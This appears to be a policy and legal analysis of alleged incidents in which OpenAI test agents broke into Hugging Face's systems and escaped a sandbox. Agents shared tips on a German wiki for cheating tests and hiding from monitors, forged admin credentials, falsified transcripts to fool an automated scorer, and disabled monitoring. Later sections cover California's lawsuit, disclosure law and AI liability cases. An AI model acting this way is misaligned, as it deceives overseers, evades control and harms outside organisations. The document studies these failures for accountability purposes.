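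The public learned about one of these incidents from outsiders. Nightingale, a group of independent researchers, found that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a little-used German programming site, over about two months. The agents used the site as a message board for tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. The activity stopped abruptly after people or systems linked to OpenAI visited the site, which suggested to the researchers that staff had found out. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but that did not address the allegation about executives.

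Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had already written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of any other such cases, and Ryan said the company refused to answer. The European Commission received an incident report about the wiki but would not say when. OpenAI may have had a legal duty to tell the Commission, but it was not legally required to answer a letter from two members of Congress.

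OpenAI responded to the criticism by writing rules for itself. The company wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. In its September 16 framework, OpenAI promises to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*.

California's lawsuit also cites an escape on September 20, but OpenAI had published an account of it on September 25, more than seven weeks before the state sued. An agent in training found a gap in the network restrictions and sent at least 20 queries to a public chatbot. One was "What is the capital of France", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*. The queries seem harmless, but OpenAI's response was poor. A reviewer acknowledged the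 alert within three minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and more than two hours passed before someone stopped the run by hand.

In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity after its most severe alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If this alert was in that class, staff missed the deadline by at least an hour and a half. Monitoring had improved since July, when no such monitor covered the tests, but the slow response limited the value of a fast alert.

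OpenAI paused training of its most capable models a second time. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent research group, had also found signs of an OpenAI agent trying to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not responded to questions about this when he wrote. In October, an outside review by METR found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

### Whether California law required a report

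SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents applies only to frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI calls the prototype comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but its summary does not give the amount of computing used to train either model. OpenAI had a duty to report the intrusion only if at least one of the two passed that threshold and the intrusion fits one of the act's four categories of incident.

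The category "access to a model's weights" does not fit, because nobody has reported that the agents stole or altered the weights of a frontier model.

**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The intrusion was the kind of event this category covers, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, but the harm was too small to qualify. No deaths or injuries were reported, and no published estimate puts the damage near $1 billion.

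OpenAI lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but under SB 53 a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury.

**Deception of the developer** is the closest match because it does not require anyone to be hurt. But it excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it, and it covers only behaviour that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

There is good evidence of deception. The agents used forged administrator credentials to get past OpenAI's controls. Wijk and colleagues found that agents falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, though only on a small scale. In the cases they saw, the agents tried to fool the automated scorer, not a person. A court would have to decide whether deceiving a company's software counts as deceiving the company. It probably should, because a developer that runs thousands of agents has to rely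 on software for most of its supervision.

The exception for tests probably does not apply either. In ExploitGym, models must attack assigned programs, and neither OpenAI's network nor Hugging Face's was among the targets. OpenAI could reply that it had reduced the safeguards to see how far the models could go, but it designed the test to measure hacking skill, not dishonesty towards OpenAI.

The condition about catastrophic risk is the most doubtful. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and wrote that current capabilities could lead to loss-of-control incidents, which supports reporting. But the agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The company could therefore defend a decision not to report the attack, although a cautious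 company would have reported it.

The wiki episode fits the deception category better in one respect, because agents there shared ways to hide from human monitors. But Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover those events.

The public does not know whether OpenAI filed a report on the Hugging Face attack. The company's August summary does not mention one, and California keeps such reports confidential. If the deception category applied and OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, the 15-day deadline was August 4. An earlier report might have been more useful. Agents used a forged credential to take over the software service on June 26. If staff had recognized the takeover when the alert came the next day, a report would have been due by July 12, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems.

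The classification also affects OpenAI's later work, because its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists investigations of any critical safety incidents among the sources for the company's risk assessments. OpenAI can still learn from an attack that falls outside the legal category, as its technical report shows, but the state may hear less about what the company learned.

### The gap between 27 and more than 80

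When California sued on November 16, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but had told investigators about more than 80, according to the state's complaint, as reported by IBTimes UK. These figures suggest that the public had heard about no more than a third of the incidents. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the total was also higher than the number outside researchers had found.

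The complaint's higher figure of 80 refers to occasions when OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing, not necessarily to successful attacks. These could range from the break-in at Hugging Face to a question about the capital of France. Bonta's office blurred the distinction by calling the attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The comparison with 27 may also be inexact if OpenAI's public reports group several episodes together. Some of the missing cases may involve flaws that other organizations are still repairing, since OpenAI's disclosure framework allows more time for incidents that affect third parties.

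Bonta's office blames OpenAI for the uncertainty because the company has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state also complains that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address its models' misbehaviour. He pointed to the technical report, the independent report and the notices sent to affected organizations. OpenAI did publish an unusual amount about the Hugging Face attack, but the state's complaint is mainly about 50 or more other incidents, which a detailed account of that attack does not explain.

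### Rogue agents or poor engineering

Konstantinos Komaitis objected to the "went rogue" headlines a day after OpenAI's disclosure. Komaitis (2026) warned in *The Real Lesson of OpenAI's 'Rogue' Agent Isn't Alignment* that the familiar debate about alignment and containment could distract people from a more important lesson. The newsletter AI Central also pointed to the engineering failures behind the attack. California's lawyers dismiss talk of rogue AI as science fiction. They call the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, they say, OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

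Much of the evidence supports the critics. OpenAI gave its agents shared credentials, left its monitors off during the tests, let a suspicious run continue in June and restarted testing after an incomplete repair. A company can change all of this without solving any deep problem in AI.

The agents' behaviour was still unusual. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognized the activity as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. A few refused, and some tried to stop others from transferring private data. Better engineering might have contained the agents without changing their willingness to attack. But OpenAI's staff had seen agents get around restrictions in May, which makes the weak sandbox and missing monitors harder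 to excuse. The engineering failures matter more for deciding who was responsible, because people at the company could have prevented them.

### Similar incidents at other developers

OpenAI's spokesperson complained that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found. This is partly true. Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests, and KPBS reports that Meta has also found its systems hacking into places they should not have entered. Hindustan Times reports that Google DeepMind's models have been involved in breaches too.

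Anthropic and OpenAI both failed to contain models they were testing. OpenAI's agents had to break out of their sandboxes, whereas Anthropic's models already had an open internet connection.

AI companies sometimes report problems with a rival's model. In October, Cohere said that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test, according to The Vanguard USA. Cohere could report this because it was running the test itself, but nobody outside OpenAI could have run such a test on the prototype.

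Nobody can yet compare the developers' records fairly. The companies have no common definition of a loss of control, and a company that searches its old logs more thoroughly will find more incidents. OpenAI's 80 or more cases could therefore reflect worse containment than its rivals', a more careful search, or both.

### What came from OpenAI, the victim and the state

OpenAI disclosed facts that Hugging Face could not have discovered alone, including which models were responsible, why they attacked and which warnings OpenAI had missed. These disclosures also had practical effects. OpenAI told the maker of the software service about the flaws its agents had found, so that other users could get fixes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the attack as one reason for the industry-wide slowdown he proposed in September.

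The public first heard of the attack from Hugging Face, five days before OpenAI announced its role. OpenAI would probably have discovered the connection anyway, because its staff found Hugging Face's credentials while investigating the later alert. But if Hugging Face had kept quiet, OpenAI would largely have controlled the timing of any announcement. The German wiki had no security team to publish a report like Hugging Face's, and that episode became public through independent researchers, employees and Reuters.

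The total of more than 80 became public only because the state investigated and then sued. California used OpenAI's own reports to build its case, which gives other developers a reason to publish less about their failures. A clear legal duty to report such incidents would reduce the advantage of keeping quiet. OpenAI still has most of the details of the incidents it has not described in public, and the state is asking a court to act before seeing them.

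## Investigations and lawsuits by state attorneys general

On November 16, 2026, California became the first state to sue OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The state accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, two claims that long predate AI. No court has ruled on the allegations.

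### From investigation to complaint

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in early September, while his office continued to monitor whether the rest of the AI industry was complying with state law. At the end of the month, the office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, which it announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Bonta said he had "additional questions" about cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company. The state's lawyers later referred to "subpoenas" in the plural, so they must have sent at least one other.

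An investigative subpoena lets California's attorney general demand documents and testimony before filing a lawsuit. If a company resists, the office has to ask a judge to enforce the demand. California sued about seven weeks after serving the September subpoena, and the lawsuit gave it another way to seek the same evidence.

The California Attorney General filed the complaint in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business. The complaint also lists 100 "Does", placeholders for defendants the state may identify later. The state's lawyers make their allegations "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for claims that a plaintiff has reason to believe but has not yet proved.

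Some of the allegations go beyond the events of July. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cites an October disclosure in which OpenAI said agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. About a month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to KPBS.

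OpenAI denies stonewalling the investigation. Its spokesperson said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

OpenAI could ask the judge to dismiss the case by filing a demurrer, which argues that the claims would fail even if every alleged fact were true. If the judge let the case proceed, the two sides would exchange evidence in discovery and then go to trial or settle. A judge would probably decide the case alone, because the California Supreme Court held in 2020 that defendants have no right to a jury when the state seeks penalties and an injunction for unfair competition.

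### Unfair competition

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The state can win by proving any one of the three:

- A practice is *unlawful* if it breaks some other law. The obvious candidates are laws against computer intrusion, but these usually require someone to act knowingly, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face.
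- Judges disagree about the test for an *unfair* practice. Many weigh the harm it causes against its usefulness to the business and the public.
- A practice is *fraudulent* if it is likely to deceive the public. The state does not have to show that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone, or that anyone believed the company and lost money as a result.

International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state accuses OpenAI of making misleading statements about the safety of its testing and of allowing agents to enter other organizations' systems without permission. The first accusation looks easier to prove because OpenAI published its promises about testing and later published facts that seem to contradict them.

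According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes secure enough to prevent real-world damage. In August the company acknowledged that the monitors which read its models' reasoning had not covered the tests that led to the attack. The state would have to produce the exact promise and show that OpenAI made it to the public and that an ordinary reader would have taken it to cover such tests. It could then use the company's internal records to establish how often OpenAI had tested models without those monitors.

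OpenAI has several possible defences. Judges often treat vague praise, such as "robust", as sales talk that no sensible customer relies on. A statement about monitoring may also have been true if it referred to released products or to most training runs. A promise that was accurate in 2024 could have become misleading when the company began running more dangerous tests, so the dates of the statements matter too. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, but a breach is evidence of deception only if the company had told the public that it followed them.

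The state also cites OpenAI's own warnings as evidence against it. The company has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to the complaint, and its current and former employees have written of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control. These statements help show that OpenAI knew the danger when it reduced its models' safeguards. A judge can consider that knowledge when setting the penalty for unfair competition, and it could also matter to the nuisance claim.

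A company could protect itself from such lawsuits by making fewer promises and warnings. SB 53 limits this strategy because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and any misleading statement in the framework could support an unfair-competition claim.

### Public nuisance

A public nuisance in California is something that injures health or interferes with the use of property, among other things, and affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable, and the state must show that OpenAI caused it. According to Reuters, the state argues that OpenAI interfered with Californians' use of their property by disrupting local organizations and services. It also argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

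The number of people affected is the weakest part of this claim. The agents broke into one company's servers and reached only five of its customers' datasets, as far as anyone has reported. The Medicare portal they entered in June was Australia's. OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but some of those incidents may have affected nobody.

The state therefore puts more weight on the danger to everyone who depends on the internet. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), Bonta objects to making the public pay to protect itself from "OpenAI's unsafe experiments". That fairly describes what happened to Hugging Face, which had to investigate and repair its systems after a test it had not agreed to join. But a judge would want evidence that similar attacks are likely, and OpenAI would point to the safeguards it has added since July.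 The state could respond by citing the agent that escaped in September and the company's finding in October that agents could switch off monitoring.

California judges have interpreted nuisance law broadly before. In a case that local governments began in 2000, judges held three companies responsible for lead paint in old houses because the companies had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. Oklahoma's Supreme Court took a narrower view in 2021, when it threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. It held that the state's nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of lawful products.

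OpenAI would have more trouble using the Oklahoma argument in California. Johnson & Johnson sold drugs that doctors then prescribed, whereas OpenAI was running the agents itself when they attacked Hugging Face, so no one else's decision came between the company's conduct and the harm.

If the state wins, the judge can order OpenAI to abate the nuisance, which means removing its cause or its effects. The lead paint companies had to pay to find and remove hazards in homes. For OpenAI, abatement could mean rebuilding its test environments, or perhaps paying to find and repair the damage its agents had done elsewhere.

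### Why the state used general law

SB 53 fits this case badly, even though it was written for companies like OpenAI. The act probably did not require the intrusion to be reported. Its ban on false statements covers only catastrophic risk and compliance with the company's framework, so it may not cover a misleading claim about sandboxes. The state would also have to prove that the models involved exceeded the act's compute threshold, and OpenAI has not published how much compute it used for them. The Unfair Competition Law has no such threshold and applies to misleading statements about any part of a business.

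Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek only fines, up to $1 million per violation. The older laws also let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to surrender profits, but the fines are much lower, at most $2,500 per violation for unfair competition.

Bonta was scrutinizing AI companies before the Hugging Face attack. In 2025 his office issued two legal advisories on how existing California laws apply to AI, and in January 2026 he began investigating sexually explicit images that people made with xAI's Grok without the subjects' consent, according to the California Attorney General's Office.

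SB 53 could still become part of the case. Breaking another law is one form of unfair competition, so if discovery showed that OpenAI had violated its safety framework or failed to report a critical safety incident, the state could ask to add a claim based on that violation.

### The 2025 restructuring agreement

California has another source of leverage over OpenAI because the company began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to reorganize to raise money more like an ordinary company. Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathleen Jennings, told OpenAI's board that the plan was "subject to review", according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter*. They wanted to protect the nonprofit's mission and urged the company to "amplify safety".

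Bonta cleared the restructuring later that year after OpenAI signed a binding agreement with his office. The company promised, among other things, to have an internal committee review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' summary of Politico's coverage.

The committee's records could help the state whatever they contain. If the committee reviewed the research prototype and approved the tests, people near the top of the company knew about the risk. If it never reviewed the prototype, OpenAI may have broken the agreement, although the company could argue that "each model" meant only models intended for release. The cover page of the complaint lists no claim for breach of the agreement, but the state could still threaten to bring one.

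A coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organizations thinks Bonta settled for too little. In May 2026 it asked him to revisit the agreement after evidence about OpenAI's governance emerged in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The Hugging Face attack two months later gave Bonta another reason to examine how OpenAI has kept its promises.

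### Counting violations

The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The simplest calculation treats every loss of control as one violation:

*80 incidents × 2 defendants × $2,500 = $400,000*

That is 0.08 percent of SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, too little to change the behaviour of a company of OpenAI's size. But the Unfair Competition Law does not define what counts as one violation, so the total penalty depends almost entirely on how the judge counts them.

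| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| The whole Hugging Face attack | 1 | $5,000 |
| Each loss of control that OpenAI acknowledged | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that joined the attack | About 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each of the agents' actions that Hugging Face logged | 17,000 | $85 million |
| Each person who saw a misleading promise, if there were a million | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

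The $85 million figure looks unrealistic because the law penalizes business practices, and an agent's individual command is hard to describe as one. Counting each misleading statement as a violation has better support. In 2020 a California judge fined Johnson & Johnson about $344 million in a case over pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. The violations included misleading brochures and package instructions. In 2022 an appeals court reduced the total to $302 million because the state had not proved what the company's sales staff said in some conversations.

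Those brochures went to doctors and patients who were deciding about an operation. OpenAI's statements about its test environments appeared in technical documents that few customers read, and California would have to estimate how many people saw them. The judge would also consider how serious the conduct was, how long it lasted, whether it was wilful and how much OpenAI can afford. OpenAI would have a strong argument that a fine of billions of dollars was excessive.

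The number of defendants is uncertain too. If the state proved its case only against OpenAI Group, every figure in the table would fall by half.

An order to change how OpenAI works may therefore matter more than the penalties. Bonta wants the judge to make the company test and develop its models safely, but an injunction has to be specific enough for the company to follow. A useful one might require live monitoring of every test of a dangerous model, or an automatic shutdown after a severe alert. The state needs details of OpenAI's systems to draft such terms, which is one reason the missing records matter.

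A company that breaks an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law can owe up to $6,000 for each violation. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a year-long breach would cost up to $2.19 million. The judge could also hold OpenAI in contempt, and the company would have to explain the breach in public.

The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from its alleged misconduct. Those profits would be hard to identify because OpenAI never sold the prototype. The state might argue that customers bought other products because they trusted the company's safety promises, or that OpenAI brought models to market sooner by testing them carelessly. Both arguments would need good financial evidence. Still, for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, 1 percent would be $5 million, more than 12 times the simplest estimate of the penalties.

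KPBS reports that California also asked for monetary damages, but the complaint's title mentions only abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and "other equitable relief". Equitable relief does not normally include damages. The judge could order OpenAI to return money or property it obtained through unfair competition, but Hugging Face would probably have to sue separately to recover the cost of the attack.

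### The other states

Fifteen other states wrote to OpenAI in August 2026 about the Hugging Face attack. They told the company that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General, a member of the coalition, the states demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the kind of testing that had led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe.

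The letter could not force OpenAI to stop testing, but its demand to preserve records has more legal effect, because judges can punish a company that destroys evidence when it has reason to expect a lawsuit. After receiving the letter, OpenAI could hardly claim that it did not expect one. Alabama also subpoenaed the company, and Reuters reports that several attorneys general are investigating breaches by its models.

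States had already sued OpenAI over a different problem, the harm that ChatGPT may do to its users and to people those users attack. Florida was the first to sue, on June 1, naming five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman personally. PPC Land (2026) reports that the complaint's ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure, as well as damages and the surrender of profits.

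The Florida Attorney General's Office accuses Altman of "reckless and willful conduct" and an "utter disregard for the risk to human life". Personal liability could influence an executive more than a fine on the company. But Florida would probably have to show that Altman took part in the misconduct, or knew about it and could have stopped it, and not just that he led the company.

Florida prosecutors have also opened a criminal investigation, after reviewing conversations between ChatGPT and the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. The civil complaint refers to two shootings in which the suspects reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning their crimes. According to Action News Jax, OpenAI replied that its models had repeatedly encouraged both suspects to seek real-world help and that it had cooperated with the police.

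On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT hurts children, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and has coached people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI said it had built protections for children and would keep improving the model.

The eight states coordinated their cases and share lawyers, but filed separately. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports long identical passages in the complaints and many claims that resemble the states' earlier ones against Meta, which settled in August. A similar settlement with OpenAI could set the same rules for ChatGPT in many states at once. If the cases go to judgment, eight courts will apply eight states' laws and may reach different results.

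No court appears to have decided the merits of any of these cases. Their legal theories differ enough that a ruling in one might have little bearing on another. An Iowa judge could find that OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT without considering how the company tests unreleased models. Florida's nuisance claim concerns a product that people chose to use, so it is more vulnerable than California's to the reasoning of Oklahoma's Supreme Court.

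The evidence also differs. In the ChatGPT cases, users or their families often have the conversations, so the states can read what the chatbot wrote without first asking OpenAI. They need the company's records mainly to show what its staff knew. California needs company records even to find out what happened in most of the 80 incidents.

### Delay and compelled evidence

Lawsuits of this kind take years. California sued Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh in 2016, and the company's last appeal failed in 2023. The lead paint case ended in 2019, after 19 years, with a settlement of $305 million, though the trial judge had ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra within three months of each other, so it could release many more models between the attack on Hugging Face and a final judgment. A preliminary injunction would be quicker, but the state would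 need persuasive evidence early.

California accuses OpenAI of withholding that evidence by refusing to give details of "the full universe of incidents" it knew about (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI did tell the state how many times it had lost control of its agents, damaging information that a company determined to hide everything would have withheld. Seven weeks is also a short time to answer a large subpoena. But OpenAI had already documented many of the incidents, and a list with dates and short descriptions would not have taken long to prepare. Judging the accusation properly would require the subpoenas, their deadlines and the company's replies.

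State officials who worry about losing revenue from AI investment could press Bonta to accept a mild settlement, though the prospect of losing it did not stop him from suing. An August report found that California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times. The investment helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

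Despite these weaknesses, a lawsuit lets California's lawyers demand OpenAI's internal messages and incident logs, and question its employees under oath, once discovery begins. No disclosure law gives the state that power. The lawyers could ask the people who restarted the tests on July 7 what they knew about the agents' message board. If OpenAI refused to cooperate, the judge could fine it or treat disputed facts as proved. Under SB 53, by contrast, officials receive a short account that the company writes itself.

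Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that the lawsuit's two main benefits could be a fuller account of what happened and a court order to improve monitoring. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation, but Myrow notes that such inquiries can also take years. California has the advantage of being OpenAI's home state.

The public may see much less of the evidence than the state's lawyers do. Judges routinely let companies keep trade secrets and security details confidential during discovery, and a settlement before trial could leave most of the evidence in private files. The states that settled with the tobacco industry in 1998 avoided this by making the companies put internal documents from the litigation online. California could demand the same of OpenAI, with exceptions for details of unfixed flaws.

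## Damages, and whether they deter

The attorneys general who sued OpenAI want penalties and court orders. People injured by an AI system usually want compensation, and have to sue privately to get it. The threat of these suits may also make developers more careful, but only if they expect to lose and to have the money to pay.

### What an injured person must prove

Most private claims against AI developers rest on negligence or product liability. To win a negligence claim, an injured person must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that its carelessness caused a loss the law recognizes. The general kind of harm must also have been foreseeable.

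Product liability focuses on the product instead of the company's conduct. The plaintiff must show that the design was defective or the warnings inadequate, and that this caused the injury. California makes design claims easier than many states do, because once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers.

Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI for the cost of the July intrusion. Product liability would be a poor fit, because OpenAI was testing its prototype and never sold it. Negligence would fit better, since OpenAI has acknowledged both the break-in and the earlier warnings. But courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, so Hugging Face would probably argue that the agents had interfered with its property by taking over its servers.

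Few victims would start with so much evidence. The victim of an anonymous cyberattack would have to identify the developer before it could sue and demand the logs. The developer's records could then bear on every disputed point:

- For causation, the logs may identify the model that acted and what it did.
- For foreseeability, earlier tests and incident reports may reveal what staff already knew.
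- For breach, internal messages may explain which safeguards staff considered and why they did without them.

The model may also be gone before the trial. Sam Nelson, aged 19, died in May 2025 after combining alcohol, Xanax and kratom, an herbal product with opioid-like effects. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take the Xanax. According to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* (2026), OpenAI responded that the conversations were with an earlier version that is no longer available. Unless the company kept a copy, the parents' experts cannot test how that version usually answered such questions. Even with a copy, they would need to ask the same question many times, because a chatbot can answer it differently each time.

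### The chatbot cases

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* produced the first important ruling in 2025. A mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots, died by suicide. The judge treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific features of its design, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). She was also not prepared to hold that its output was speech protected by the First Amendment. These rulings decided only whether the case could go ahead. Character.AI later settled, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death.

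The largest group of private cases concerns ChatGPT. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated 12 of them, so one judge can handle the questions they share. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI gave ChatGPT a "sycophantic design", one that pleases and agrees with users even when they are delusional or suicidal. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight cases. Five involve the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In four, the plaintiffs also rely on a rule that treats breaking a protective statute as negligence. They cite California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, but it will be hard to prove that a company acted deliberately when its software wrote the messages.

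OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in these proceedings. If the judge agrees that it is a service and not a product, the product liability claims could fail, leaving the families to prove negligence.

OpenAI has made a similar argument in Florida, where survivors and victims' families are suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it added that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the new versions too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

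The defence that the harm was unforeseeable is stronger in the shooting cases than in most of the suicide cases, where users often told the chatbot directly about their distress. In Florida, much depends on what the gunman typed and whether OpenAI's monitoring flagged it. The conversations contain what he typed, but finding out whether it was flagged requires the company's records.

Two other defences look weaker. Since January 2026, California has barred developers from arguing that they are not liable because an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though plaintiffs must still prove causation and foreseeability. Nelson's parents cite this law, but a judge may have to decide whether it applies to a death that happened before it took effect.

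The other defence is Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's answers come from the company's own system, which makes the protection harder to claim. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that courts had rejected the defence for chatbots. Two weeks earlier, National Law Review had described it as unsettled but unlikely to succeed. The two accounts can both be right, because one trial judge's ruling does not bind another.

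The victims also include people who never used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT allegedly supported his belief that she was spying on him. Both estates sued OpenAI, hers in state court and his in federal court. On April 13, 2026, a federal judge refused to throw out the son's case as a duplicate, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026). The judge reasoned that whether the chatbot encouraged violence towards others and whether it encouraged self-harm are different questions. OpenAI may therefore have to defend the same design in both courts.

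Plaintiffs keep filing new cases. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three from October. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness who died by suicide. In the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic.

In March 2026 a California jury accepted a comparable claim about social media, finding Meta and Google liable for a young woman's depression and suicidal thoughts after concluding that the companies had not adequately warned Instagram and YouTube users. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Design to Prevent Youth Mental Health Harms* (2026), published by the research organization RAND, expects appeals. It also describes litigation as retrospective, case-specific, and slow compared with the spread of chatbots among teenagers, 64 percent of whom reported using them in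 2025.

### When liability is enough

The economist Steven Shavell identified four conditions that determine when the threat of damages is enough to control a danger and when the government should also set rules in advance (*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, 1983, published in a law journal in 1984). The last column of the table applies them to frontier AI.

| Condition | Liability works well when | Prior regulation is needed when | Frontier AI |
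|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Companies understand their own risks better than officials do | Officials understand the risks better | Favours liability, because developers hold most of the evidence |
| Ability to pay | Companies could pay for all the harm they might do | The harm could exceed their assets | Favours regulation for catastrophes |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can tell who harmed them | Harm is widely spread or hard to trace | Favours liability for chatbot injuries and regulation for anonymous cyberattacks |
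| Administrative cost | Accidents are rare, so few cases reach court | Checking companies in advance costs little | Unclear, though officials would have only a few large developers to check |

The best argument for liability is that developers know more than officials do. An official may therefore demand useless precautions and miss useful ones, whereas a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to find the right precautions itself.

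Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put the argument into mathematics. A company chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, so as to make this total as small as possible:

*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*

Here *x* is what the company spends on preventing accidents, and *p(x)* is the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises. The harm from an accident is *h*, the chance that victims sue is *q*, and the company's assets are *y*. The company pays at most *min(h, y)*, the smaller of harm and assets, because it cannot pay more than it has. The best level of spending for society instead minimizes *x + p(x) × h*. The two totals match only if victims always sue and the company can pay in full. Otherwise the company spends too little.

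### A precaution worth $1 billion

Shavell's formula implies a simple test for any single precaution. If *q* also covers the chance that the victims win, a developer gains from the precaution only if:

*cost < (reduction in the chance of harm) × (chance of being held liable) × (the smaller of harm and assets)*

Suppose a precaution would reduce the chance of $100 billion in harm by one percentage point, making it worth $1 billion to society. Suppose also that the company can pay only $20 billion in damages and that the chance of a court holding it liable is 50 percent. The precaution is then worth 1 percent × 50 percent × $20 billion, or $100 million, to the company. If it cost $300 million, taking it would leave society $700 million better off but the company $200 million worse off.

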